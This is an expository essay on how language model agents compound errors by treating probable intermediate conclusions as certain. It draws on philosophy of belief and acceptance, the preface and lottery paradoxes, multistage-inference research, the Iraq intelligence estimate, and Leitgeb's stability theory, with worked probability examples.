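# How language model agents compound error by treating intermediate conclusions as settled

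## Treating a probable conclusion as settled

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reasons about a task, acts through tools such as a code editor or a web search, and reads the results. Agents repair software, compare documents and operate websites, and one task can take hundreds of steps. Along the way, an agent draws many intermediate conclusions, for example that a certain file contains the bug, that two records describe the same customer, or that "next Friday" in an email means the 12th. Most of these are only probable when the agent reaches them. If later steps treat them as certain, a mistake at step 10 becomes part of the basis for step 11 and for whatever follows from it.

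Philosophers have long asked when a reasoner may take a probable claim for granted. In the 1970s, psychologists measured how people neglect uncertainty when they base one uncertain inference on another.

### The agent loop

Each turn of the loop starts with a thought, a passage in which the model works out what to do next. The model then issues an action, such as a command to run a test. The software around the model carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the test's output or an error message. It adds all three to the context window, the text that the model can read at once, and the model rereads the window before writing the next thought. The full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations on one task is a trajectory, or run. When a run outgrows the window, the software cuts or summarizes the older text. Many agents also save notes to read later in the same run or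 in another one.

Suppose an agent is investigating why a web application shows users out-of-date prices. At step 12 it writes that the cause is probably the cache, which stores recent answers for reuse. At step 13 it writes that, since the cache causes the bug, it will shorten the time the cache keeps each answer. The agent has dropped the word "probably" and started treating its guess as a fact, though it learned nothing new between the two steps. From step 14 onward, both sentences sit in the context window as plain text, alongside file contents and test results. The agent's uncertainty is recorded only in hedges such as "probably" or "reportedly", and a summary or stored note can easily keep the claim but omit the hedge. The model can reconsider step 12, but the loop does not require it to.

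### Credence, belief and acceptance

Philosophers distinguish two states that this example treats as one, credence and outright belief. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability, while an outright belief has no degrees. Julia Staffel's *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?* distinguishes them by their role in reasoning. Someone who relies on an outright belief rules out the possibility that it is false, but someone who reasons with a high credence keeps that possibility open. For example, a guest deciding what to bring to a vegan brunch will plan differently depending on whether she takes it for granted that the cookies contain no butter or only thinks it very likely. Philosophers disagree about how the two states should relate. One popular answer, the Lockean thesis, is that it is rational to believe a claim exactly when one's rational credence in it reaches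 some threshold.

Accepting a claim is different from believing it. L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who did most to separate the two, took belief to be a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers it, and acceptance to be a policy of using the claim as a premise, whether or not one has that feeling. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing in it. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) adds that acceptance is relative to a context. Practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim for one purpose but not for another to which it is equally relevant. A traveler who must not miss a ferry may plan on the train being twenty minutes late, though she thinks it will probably be on time and would bet accordingly. Bratman rightly distinguishes this from mere supposition or pretense, since the traveler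 does leave home earlier.

Acceptance is the most useful of these notions for agents because it can be observed in a run, when a claim appears as a premise in a later thought or action without its uncertainty. Whether a language model has beliefs, or feels anything to be true, is disputed and hard to test. The philosophers' notion fits agents less well in one respect, since philosophers usually treat acceptance as voluntary. Staffel points out that people, by contrast, form outright beliefs automatically and mostly without noticing. An agent likewise seldom says that it has decided to take a claim for granted, and just omits the hedge when it uses the claim again. It therefore seems best to use "acceptance" broadly, for any use of a claim as a premise without its uncertainty, whether or not the use is deliberate and whatever the credence in the claim.

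### Why a limited reasoner has to accept something

An agent should sometimes treat a probable conclusion as settled, because doing so leaves fewer possibilities to track. Twenty open yes-or-no questions have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of answers, and a complete account of the uncertainty about them needs a probability for each combination. Twenty probabilities would be enough if the questions were all independent, but in a debugging task they rarely are. Accepting an answer to one question halves the number of combinations, and accepting answers to ten leaves 1,024.

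Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that probabilistic inference is NP-hard, which means that every known general method takes time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Problems become easier when many of the truth values are known. Staffel takes this to support a common explanation that people have outright beliefs because they let them ignore small chances of error.

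In her example, you want to know how likely it is to rain at a tennis match, but you have forgotten which city the match is in. Your credences are 0.48 for New York, 0.48 for Boston and 0.04 for Los Angeles, and the chances of rain in the three cities are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.1. The full calculation weights each chance of rain by your credence in that city and gives 0.772. If you treat it as settled that the match is in New York or Boston, you average 0.7 and 0.9 and get 0.8, which is slightly too high but much quicker to calculate.

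Staffel's paper is mainly about a problem with this simplification. Once Los Angeles is ruled out, the other two credences should each rise from 0.48 to 0.5 so that they add up to 1. She calls this adjustment pseudo-conditionalization. It works like conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for updating on new evidence, except that the thinker rules out a possibility without learning anything. Adjusting all of one's credences this way is as demanding as the exact reasoning that belief was supposed to spare us, so Staffel concludes that people do not do it. Rougher methods leave inconsistent credences. Suppose a thinker has credence 0.96 in A, made up of 0.86 for A with B and 0.10 for A without B. If she rounds A up to 1 and changes nothing else, the two parts still add up to only 0.96.

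Staffel thinks this tradeoff is usually worthwhile. If the accepted claim was already very probable, so that its credence changes by only about 0.05, the neglected adjustments are small and have little effect on accuracy. She makes an exception when the stakes are high: someone deciding whether to buy travel insurance should not assume there will be no accident. People do seem to consider small risks again when an error would be serious. Her defense therefore depends on reasoners accepting only very probable claims and reconsidering them when the stakes rise, and nothing in the agent loop guarantees that an agent will do either.

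The defense also applies to reasoners without beliefs. *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, a reply to this literature, argues that a problem becomes easier because of how the reasoner represents it, so accepting or even imagining a conclusion can simplify the problem just as believing it can. An agent can therefore get the benefit, and run the risk, even if we don't know what it believes.

### What acceptance costs

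The cache example can now take some numbers. The agent has credence 0.7 that the cache causes the bug. Its planned fix will work with probability 0.9 if the cache is to blame and 0.1 if it is not. The correct forecast for the fix is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

An agent that takes the cache as given leaves out the second term and the weight on the first, so it reports 0.9. That implies a one-in-ten chance of failure, when the full calculation gives one in three.

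The size of this error depends on the credence in the accepted claim (*c*), the probability of success if the claim is true (*a*) and the probability of success if it is false (*b*). The correct forecast is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, but the agent reports *a*, so the error is (1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*). This is the doubt the agent ignored multiplied by how much the chance of success depends on the claim. The error is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for the cache and 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028 for the tennis match. If the fix would work equally well whatever the cause, *a* equals *b* and the error is zero, however uncertain the claim is.

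A claim that the agent accepts at a credence of 0.7 will be false three times in ten if its credences are well calibrated. In those cases the agent edits the wrong component, writes tests for the edit and describes the bug wrongly in its notes. Accepting the claim can also stop the agent from looking for evidence against it. Reading the database log might take one step and show that the stale prices come from somewhere else. That step is worth taking at a credence of 0.7, but an agent that regards the matter as closed has no reason to take it.

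The same thing can happen when the agent comes across contrary evidence without looking for it. Suppose the agent applies the fix and the fix fails. Failure had probability 0.1 if the cache was to blame and 0.9 if it was not, so by Bayes' theorem the credence in the cache should fall from 0.7 to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21, and the agent should look for another cause. If it has in effect set the claim to 1, the credence stays at 1, because evidence that is possible if the claim is true cannot lower a probability of 1. The agent must then explain the failure in some other way (the cache still keeps answers too long, the test is unreliable) and go on repairing the cache. Each of these explanations could be right, which is part of why the error is hard to see from within the run. A real agent may be less rigid and reconsider after a failed test, but it can more easily overlook a log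 entry that does not quite fit.

The philosopher Jane Friedman holds that stopping inquiry is part of outright belief, so it is somehow incoherent to believe a complete answer to a question while still inquiring into it. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel applies this idea to unfinished reasoning. She calls attitudes held during reasoning transitional and those that conclude it terminal. Credences and suspended judgments can be either, but if Friedman is right, beliefs can only be terminal. In one of Staffel's examples, a detective is at first 90 percent confident that Fred committed a murder, because the real murderer planted evidence against him. She then notices details that do not fit, and her confidence falls to 2 percent by the time she finishes. Her early confidence was reasonable at the time, and it did no damage because she held it as a transitional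 attitude.

Another case is closer to an agent's situation. A logic student works through a truth table and becomes 80 percent confident that a formula is a tautology, true in every possible case. She means to check the result with a proof, but she runs out of time and writes "tautology" on the test sheet without noting how confident she is. Staffel observes that people are normally reluctant to act on or assert opinions they form partway through reasoning, and that they qualify these opinions when they must report them. She also describes them as stepping stones that the thinker mostly keeps apart from her other opinions and discards as the reasoning moves on. An agent's intermediate conclusions, by contrast, stay in its context window, where later thoughts can draw on any of them.

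An agent can rightly settle some conclusions in the middle of a run. While investigating the murder, the detective decides that Fred did not drop the cigarette butts at the scene, because they have filters and she has only seen him smoke filterless ones. Staffel counts this as a terminal attitude, since it settles the smaller question about the butts even though the larger question remains open. Most of an agent's intermediate conclusions answer small questions like this one. It is hard to tell whether the agent has settled such a question or moved on without settling it. Staffel concedes that the line is not sharp, since an opinion that is one thinker's final answer may be only a preliminary step for another.

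There is also no agreed standard for judging opinions held partway through reasoning. *Pro tem rationality* argues that the usual notions of justification suit conclusions but fit unfinished reasoning badly, and it proposes a separate notion for unfinished reasoning. Staffel (2025) discusses this notion at book length in *Unfinished business*. Relatedly, *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence* proposes that when a thinker learns she may have reasoned badly, her opinion is no longer justified as a conclusion but may still be justified as a provisional opinion. This seems a sensible rule for an agent that blames the cache and then discovers it misread a timestamp in reaching that conclusion. It can keep the cache as a working guess and reopen the question.

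### The same error in people

Psychologists call this kind of chain multistage inference. *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) defines it as a series of inferences in which the output of each stage becomes the input to the next. An army analyst might infer the posture of an enemy's striking force from reports, then infer certain indications from that posture, and then infer a likely course of action from those indications. Each uncertain step makes the original reports weaker evidence about the enemy's course of action.

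*The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference* (Johnson, 1974), a companion study for the US Army, described two shortcuts that people might take. With the "as if" strategy, they treat a report as though its source were perfectly reliable. With the "best guess" strategy, whose errors Steiger and Gettys had examined in 1972, they focus on the most likely state of affairs at each stage and neglect the others, perhaps adjusting the final estimate slightly. With the numbers from the cache example, an event is nine times as probable under one hypothesis as under its rival (0.9 against 0.1), and the source reporting it is right 70 percent of the time. The report has probability 0.66 under the first hypothesis and 0.34 under the second, so it favors the first by less than two to one. Someone using the "as if" strategy counts it as nine to one, and someone who reduces the odds by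 multiplying nine by 0.7 still gets more than six to one.

People in the experiments were overconfident in some conditions and too cautious in others. When Johnson gave soldiers reports from sources of stated reliability, their odds were mostly too cautious compared with the Bayesian answer. But as reliability fell, their odds did not fall fast enough, and at the lowest level they were generally too high. Johnson and Halpin tested the effect of added stages more directly. They had eighteen enlisted men work through 24 problems, identifying the type of an enemy division from information about the division, one of its battalions or one of its companies. The more stages there were between the information and the answer, the more extreme the men's estimates became relative to the correct ones. The samples were small. Because the men were given the probabilities, the result shows a failure to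 combine uncertainties they had already been told about.

Splitting a problem into stages and calculating the result does not always help. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, describe two 1973 experiments in which Gettys and colleagues compared people's direct judgments with staged calculation. In the first, which used familiar facts about students, direct judgments were almost as accurate as calculation. Calculation was clearly more accurate only in the second, an abstract puzzle about drawing from urns.

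A well-known case outside the laboratory is the US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programs. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) calls it "layering" when analysts build an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. The Committee considered layering legitimate and often useful, but it criticized the analysts for doing it in several important instances "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments."

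One chain began when analysts took the presence of a tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. That sign was their main basis for judging that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied mainly on that second judgment to reach a third, that Iraq had resumed making chemical agents and held as much as 500 metric tons of them. The estimate hedged the tonnage with "probably" and "possibly", but readers could not see that this judgment depended on two earlier ones that were also uncertain.

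The Committee also documented the second harm, that people stopped checking whether the conclusion was true. Those who ran human sources had instructions to find out the location and extent of Iraq's banned weapons, but none to find out whether the weapons existed. Analysts tended to regard sources who denied the programs as lying or ignorant, and they attributed the shortage of evidence to Iraqi concealment. When UN inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons plant in late 2002 and found no sign of weapons work, analysts attributed the finding to the inspectors' inexperience. The agencies already had procedures for challenging such assumptions, including "red teams" and devil's advocates, but the Committee found that nobody had used them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, the CIA's deputy director said on the day the findings came out that every such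 estimate now went through a devil's advocate review before publication.

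## The preface paradox: many probable claims, one improbable whole

In the cache example, an agent relied on one doubtful claim, and one line of arithmetic was enough to calculate the harm. On a long task, an agent relies on dozens of claims at once. Each may be very probable even though it is improbable that all of them are true. Philosophers have studied this problem since the 1960s through two puzzles, the preface paradox and the lottery paradox.

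### The author and the lottery

The logician David Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, imagined an author who believes every statement in his new book. Readers and reviewers found mistakes in his earlier books, so he also believes the new one contains a mistake. Makinson quotes a real author, R. L. Wilder, who thanked his colleagues in the preface to a 1952 book on the foundations of mathematics and took the blame for "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein".

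If the book's statements are s₁ to sₙ, believing that the book contains a mistake means believing that "s₁ and s₂ and … and sₙ" is false. The author also believes each statement, so his beliefs cannot all be true, and he can see this. Yet each belief seems reasonable, since he has grounds for every statement and his record is good evidence that he has missed a mistake.

Makinson tentatively suggested that "rational" can describe either a single belief or a whole set of beliefs, and that the example shows only that the author's beliefs are rational one by one. He acknowledged the unwelcome consequence that the author must change his beliefs if he wants the set to be rational. It is hard to see how the author could do this, because, as Cevolani (2017) points out in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, an author who knew which statements were wrong would not accept them in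 the first place.

Henry Kyburg had published the lottery paradox four years earlier. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, which seems high enough to justify believing it will lose. Someone who believes this of every ticket and combines those beliefs concludes that no ticket will win, though she knows one will.

A debugging agent can get into the same position. Suppose it knows that exactly one of twenty files contains the bug, but not which one. It can then be 95% confident that any given file is clean. If it rules out files one at a time on that basis, it will rule out all twenty.

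### Why a threshold for belief conflicts with closure

Both puzzles come from combining the Lockean thesis with a second principle, closure. To state these principles exactly, let B be the set of claims a person rationally believes, and let P(a) be her rational credence in a claim a.

**Lockean thesis:** a is in B if and only if P(a) ≥ r, where the threshold r lies above 0.5 and below 1.

**Closure:** if a₁, …, aₙ are all in B, and c follows logically from them, then c is in B.

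Richard Foley named the Lockean thesis after remarks in John Locke's *Essay* that suggest it. The chapter *Closure* (2015) states the other principle in terms of acceptance, saying that anyone who can rationally accept each claim in a set can rationally accept whatever follows from the set. The paradoxes need only the case in which the conclusion c is the conjunction "a₁ and … and aₙ". In *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), Flaminio, Godo and colleagues note that, given the Lockean thesis, this case is as strong as the full principle. Whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim, so if the conjunction reaches the threshold, everything that follows from it does too.

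Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the author makes twenty independent claims, each with credence 0.95. He then rationally believes every claim. By closure, he also rationally believes their conjunction, so by the Lockean thesis his credence in it must be at least 0.95. But the probability that all twenty claims are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the two principles cannot both hold. With 59 or more such claims, the conjunction's probability falls below 0.05. The Lockean thesis then makes it rational for the author to believe that the book contains a mistake while still believing every claim in it, which is the situation Makinson described.

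According to the Lockean thesis, high credence is both sufficient and necessary for rational belief. In *The Lockean Thesis*, Silva uses the lottery paradox to challenge sufficiency, because one way out of the paradox is to deny that long odds alone entitle anyone to believe that a ticket will lose. He uses the preface paradox to challenge necessity, with a thousand separate memories of what you did last year instead of a book's claims. It seems rational to believe each memory. If rational belief is closed under conjunction, it is then also rational to believe all thousand together, however improbable that is.

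An agent's intermediate conclusions are usually more like the memories than the tickets, because each has some evidence behind it, such as a log entry or a test result. Refusing to believe things based on odds alone would keep the agent from clearing all twenty files without reading them, but it would not help with twenty conclusions that each have decent support.

### How low the probability of the whole can fall

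Multiplying the twenty credences is correct only if the claims are independent. The uncertainty of a claim is the probability that it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the logician Ernest Adams's first main result, which Patrick Suppes originally established in 1966, is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This holds whether or not the premises are independent, because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

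A conjunction also cannot be more probable than its least probable member. Together these facts give the Fréchet bounds. If the claims have uncertainties u₁, …, uₙ, then

max(0, 1 − (u₁ + … + uₙ)) ≤ P(a₁ and … and aₙ) ≤ the smallest P(aᵢ).

If twenty claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true, their chances of being false add up to 1, so the probability that all twenty are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. It is 0 for the twenty files, because exactly one of the "clean" verdicts must be wrong. It is 0.95 when the claims are either all true or all false, as they would be if an agent copied twenty figures from one spreadsheet that is either entirely current or entirely out of date.

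| Number of claims | All true, if each has 0.95 and they are independent | Lowest possible probability that all are true | Credence each claim needs to guarantee 0.9 for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.999 |

The last column comes from dividing a total uncertainty of 0.1 equally among the claims. If the claims are independent, the probability each one needs is only slightly lower, at about 0.9947 for twenty claims.

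These figures assume that the conclusion needs every claim, but often it doesn't. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, conclude that someone whose premises each have uncertainty ε must either use only about 1/ε premises or reason with some redundancy, so that the conclusion can still hold if a few premises are false. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. It would be rash to conclude that exactly 629 are, but "at least 600" seems safe.

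Adams's refined bound shows how much the redundancy helps. It gives each premise a weight of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group containing that premise whose removal would break the argument, but would not if any one member were kept. The conclusion "at least 600" still follows after removing any 29 of the 629 reports, but not after removing 30, so each report has a weight of 1/30. If each report has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.01 / 30, or about 0.21, however the errors are related. The claim that all 629 reports are correct could have a probability as low as zero, and would have a probability of only about 0.002 if the errors were independent.

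Redundancy can reduce error much less than it appears to, though. Suppose an agent needs one fact and finds two pages that state it, each with a 0.1 chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both pages are wrong is 0.01. If one page copied the other, that chance is still 0.1. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, one that requires evidence and does not follow from logic alone. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure deduction but would be unjustified without that assumption.

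### Replies to the paradox as rules for an agent

Many philosophers, including Kyburg, Foley and David Christensen, respond by giving up closure. They allow a person to believe each of several claims without believing the conjunction. Silva illustrates the appeal with twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9. Their conjunction has a probability of about 0.28, so closure would make it rational to believe something the believer can see is much more likely to be false than true.

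Rejecting closure lets an agent keep each conclusion without assuming that all of them are correct. This is right but incomplete, because the agent's next step usually depends on several conclusions at once. Suppose it edits a settings file because it has concluded that the cache causes the bug, that this file controls the cache, and that no other file overrides it. The edit depends on all three claims being true, even if the agent never writes them down as one claim. Rejecting closure implies that such a step may be unsafe, but it gives the agent no way to tell when the step is safe.

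Giving up closure also seems to weaken a common way of arguing. Thorn, in *Against Deductive Closure*, rejects the principle but notes that everyday practice appears to presuppose it, for example when we get someone to abandon a belief by showing that her beliefs entail something she won't accept. Adams's sum preserves much of this practice. If several claims contradict one another, at least one must be false, so their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. Three claims at 0.95 have a total uncertainty of only 0.15, so an agent that finds three such claims in conflict must have been too confident about at least one of them. Thirty claims at 0.95 total 1.5, so if it takes all thirty to produce a conflict, every credence could still be reasonable. An agent without closure should therefore still stop when a few of its conclusions conflict.

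James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens keep the probability threshold for belief but limit how many beliefs may be combined. At a threshold of 0.95, any nineteen believed claims are consistent, because their probabilities of being false add up to no more than 0.95. Twenty may not be, as the files show. Even consistent claims can be unlikely to all be true, and for nineteen claims at 0.95 the chance may be only 0.05. An agent can safely combine up to nine such claims if its conclusion must be more probable than not, but only two if the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.9.

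This reply is the easiest to turn into a working rule. The agent adds up the uncertainties of the premises that a conclusion depends on, and when the total exceeds what the task can tolerate, it checks the most uncertain premise before going on. The rule doesn't assume that the premises are independent. But it works only if the agent has recorded a roughly correct uncertainty for each premise, which an agent that dropped the "probably" at step 13 has not done. The rule can also be too cautious, since it treats twenty figures from one spreadsheet as twenty separate risks.

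Hannes Leitgeb replied to the preface paradox in 2014 by questioning what the author believes. He argued that someone who publishes a great many statements asserts only that the vast majority are true, so admitting to errors in the preface does not contradict the book. One of his examples, which Cevolani also discusses, is a laboratory that publishes a database of experimental results. If twenty independent claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that at least eighteen are true is about 0.92. Without independence, it is still at least two-thirds.

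Others have tried to clear the author of inconsistency. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, argues that a satisfactory solution should make the author's beliefs consistent, and offers a theory of belief that does so. Cevolani holds that the author accepts the whole book as the closest he can get to the truth, while granting that it is probably false. Scientists can accept Newton's theory in the same way, because although it is false, it is closer to the truth than the true but uninformative statement that the planets orbit the sun. Cevolani also proves that, for a book of logically independent basic statements, accepting all and only the statements above a certain threshold gives the greatest expected closeness to the truth.

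Whether an agent can use Leitgeb's or Cevolani's reply depends on what it will do with its conclusions. If it is compiling a table of five hundred product prices, getting 95 percent of them right is still useful, and a reader who looks up one price has only a 5 percent chance of finding a wrong one. If it is writing a script to move a database and relies on twenty claims about how the tables are linked, one false claim may be enough to corrupt the data, and the agent can know that most of the claims are true without knowing which one to check. One false claim can likewise spoil a chain of reasoning in which each conclusion supports the next.

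Some philosophers try to save more of the original principles. Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, restrict the rules for reasoning from beliefs, so that high credence remains sufficient for rational belief but is no longer necessary. Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio (2021), in *How to Believe Long Conjunctions of Beliefs*, keep both closure and the Lockean thesis, but must then accept what they call "quasi-dogmatism", the view that a rational person believes only what is nearly certain. The last column of the table suggests how restrictive this is. An agent that accepted only claims at 0.995 or above would rarely accept the likely cause of a bug, and would lose most of the simplification that made acceptance worthwhile.

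Both principles can also hold together at lower credences if those credences follow the right pattern. Leitgeb showed this with his stability condition, under which a belief must remain more probable than not after the believer learns anything compatible with it. Flaminio and colleagues calculate that if a person's beliefs together leave n possibilities open, their conjunction must have a probability above n/(n + 1) to meet this condition. An agent that has accepted an answer to each of twenty yes-or-no questions has left one possibility open, so its answers need a joint probability above one half. Twenty independent answers at 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36, so they don't meet the condition.

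Thorn objects to any view that combines closure with a minimum credence for belief. On such a view, two people could have the same evidence for a claim, the same stakes and the same degree of caution, yet it could be rational for only one of them to believe it. This seems odd as an account of belief but less odd as a rule about premises, because whether an agent can safely rely on one more uncertain claim depends on how many it is already relying on.

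### When multiplying the stages misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, warns against inferring too quickly from this arithmetic that any long chain of reasoning is nearly worthless. He describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists the stages that an outcome supposedly requires, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely.

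Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each, which comes to 1 in 64. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

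Yudkowsky finds three errors in reasoning of this kind. People multiply the unconditional probabilities of the stages, when each should be conditional on success at all the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and forecasters find it hard to imagine in advance how much they would revise their view. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, though Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so listing enough stages can make any outcome look improbable.

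The label itself is contentious. Yudkowsky's other example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. One commenter said that the name blurs the difference between making these errors and simply dividing a problem into stages. Another reader passed on a remark that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting competition, used staged estimates all the time. These objections seem right. The chain rule of probability,

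P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

is exact, and the errors lie in what people put into it.

When an agent's claims share a source, conditioning each claim on the earlier ones can greatly change the probability that all of them are right. Suppose an agent takes ten claims from a manual that is equally likely to be up to date or old. Each claim is right with probability 0.99 if the manual is up to date and 0.81 if it is old. Each claim therefore has a probability of 0.9, and multiplying ten of these gives 0.35. The correct probability that all ten are right is the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.81¹⁰, or about 0.51. If the first nine claims turn out to be right, the manual is probably up to date, so the tenth has a probability above 0.9. How strongly a real agent's steps depend on one another has to be measured.

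A result can still be right when one of its premises is false, so the chance that every step holds can be lower than the chance that the result is right. In the cache example, multiplying 0.7 by 0.9 gives a 0.63 chance that the cache is to blame and the fix works. The correct forecast that the fix works was 0.66, because it also has a small chance of working if the cache is not to blame. The gap would be much larger for an agent that tests each edit and undoes the ones that fail.

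Yudkowsky's warning matters little when a result needs every claim, the errors have separate causes and the probabilities come from records of how often such claims were right. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the right answer. Even if the claims depend on each other, the chance that all of them are true can't exceed the probability of the least likely one, so a chain that includes an essential claim with a probability of 0.6 has at most a 0.6 chance of being entirely correct.

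The opposite error is also possible. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many ways something could happen can make it look too likely. Suppose an agent thinks of ten independent ways to rescue a failing plan and gives each a 10 percent chance of working. It will put the chance that at least one works at 65 percent. If each actually has a 3 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is only 26 percent.

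## Leitgeb's stability theory: when a belief is safe to build on

The stability condition, which twenty independent answers at 0.95 each fail to meet, is part of a theory that Leitgeb develops in his book *The Stability of Belief*. Its central idea, the Humean thesis (after David Hume), is that believing a claim means giving it a stably high probability. If the theory works, an agent can identify conclusions that it may combine freely and keep relying on as it learns more.

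### The theorem and its test

We can treat a claim as the set of possibilities in which it is true, where each possibility is a complete answer to the questions the agent is considering. A claim is stable if its probability stays above one half whenever the agent learns something compatible with it. Leitgeb proved the following for any finite number of possibilities, excluding those with probability zero.

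The stability theorem applies to a person whose credences obey the probability axioms. Her beliefs are consistent, closed under logical consequence and in line with the Lockean thesis for some threshold above one half if and only if, for some stable claim A, she believes exactly what follows from A.

The threshold is then the probability of A. This is a modified Lockean thesis, since the person has to choose a threshold that suits her probabilities and can't fix it in advance.

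To check whether A is stable, an agent only needs to consider the worst thing it could learn that is compatible with A. Let *m* be the probability of the least probable possibility inside A, and *o* the total probability of everything outside A. The worst case is learning that the truth is either that one possibility or something outside A, because this leaves as little of A as possible and rules out none of the alternatives. A's probability then becomes *m*/(*m* + *o*). A is stable if and only if this is above one half, which means *m* > *o*.

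The same inequality explains why closure holds. Any claim that follows from A is at least as probable as A, so it reaches the threshold. A claim that doesn't follow from A leaves out at least one of A's possibilities, so it loses at least *m* in probability and gains at most *o* from possibilities outside A. If *m* > *o*, its probability is below the threshold. If *m* ≤ *o*, replacing the least probable possibility in A with everything outside A gives a claim that reaches the threshold but doesn't follow from A. Flaminio and colleagues use this replacement in their 2025 proof. *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the stable claims are exactly those that generate closed Lockean belief sets.

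Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a crash. It gives the login code a probability of 0.45, the database 0.35, the network code 0.15 and the display code 0.05. "The login code" fails the test, since the other causes total 0.55. "The login code or the database" passes, because even the database, the less probable of the two, has a higher probability than the 0.20 total for the remaining causes. If the agent then rules out the login code, the probability of this second claim falls from 0.80 to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64.

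"Not the display code" also passes, at 0.95, because the network code's 0.15 is more than the display code's 0.05. Flaminio and colleagues describe a quick way to find all the stable claims. List the possibilities from most to least probable, and look for any that outweighs everything less probable combined. Each one forms a stable claim when joined with everything more probable than it. Here the database and the network code both qualify, which gives the claims "the database" and "the database or the network code".

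Raising the threshold can break closure. At 0.80, the agent believes "the login code or the database" and whatever follows from it. At 0.85, it believes "not the network code" (0.85) and "not the display code" (0.95), but not their conjunction, "the login code or the database", because its probability is only 0.80. At 0.95, closure holds again, and the strongest belief is "not the display code".

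Mierzewski (2025) explains in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* that Leitgeb's theory comes in two versions. Under the stability rule, the agent must believe the strongest stable claim. Under the Humean thesis, it may stop at a weaker stable claim, and for Leitgeb the choice depends on the stakes and on the believer's interests and attention. For example, an agent about to read some code could assume that the fault is in the login code or the database, while one about to delete a component might assume only that the fault is not in the display code.

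### Thirteen claims, but not fourteen

Suppose there are several independent claims, each with probability 0.95, and a possibility is one way of assigning true or false to all of them. Each additional false claim makes a possibility 19 times less probable (0.95/0.05). The conjunction of all the claims contains a single possibility, so it is stable exactly when its probability is above one half. A conjunction of thirteen claims is therefore stable, with probability 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.513, but adding a fourteenth lowers the probability to 0.488 and makes it unstable.

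One might expect the agent to fall back on "at least thirteen of the fourteen are true", which has a probability of 0.85. But that claim includes possibilities in which one particular claim is false, each with a probability of only 0.026, and the chance that two or more are false is 0.153. In general, "at most *k* of the fourteen are false" is stable only if

C(14, *k*+1)/19 + C(14, *k*+2)/19² + … < 1,

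where C(14, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* claims from fourteen. When *k* is 11, the first term is 91/19, which is already too large. When *k* is 12, the sum is 14/19 + 1/361, or about 0.74. The strongest belief left is therefore that at least two of the fourteen claims are true. This remains the answer up to eighteen claims. From nineteen on, and so for twenty, the agent may believe only that at least one is true.

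The limit depends heavily on how probable each claim is. An agent can accept up to six independent claims together if each has probability 0.9, 68 at 0.99 and 692 at 0.999. A long plan therefore needs either very reliable steps or regular checking. If an agent has accepted thirteen claims at 0.95 and needs another, it can verify one of them first, so that claim no longer counts toward the limit. Shared sources also help, since the agent can accept all twenty figures from the earlier spreadsheet together at 0.95.

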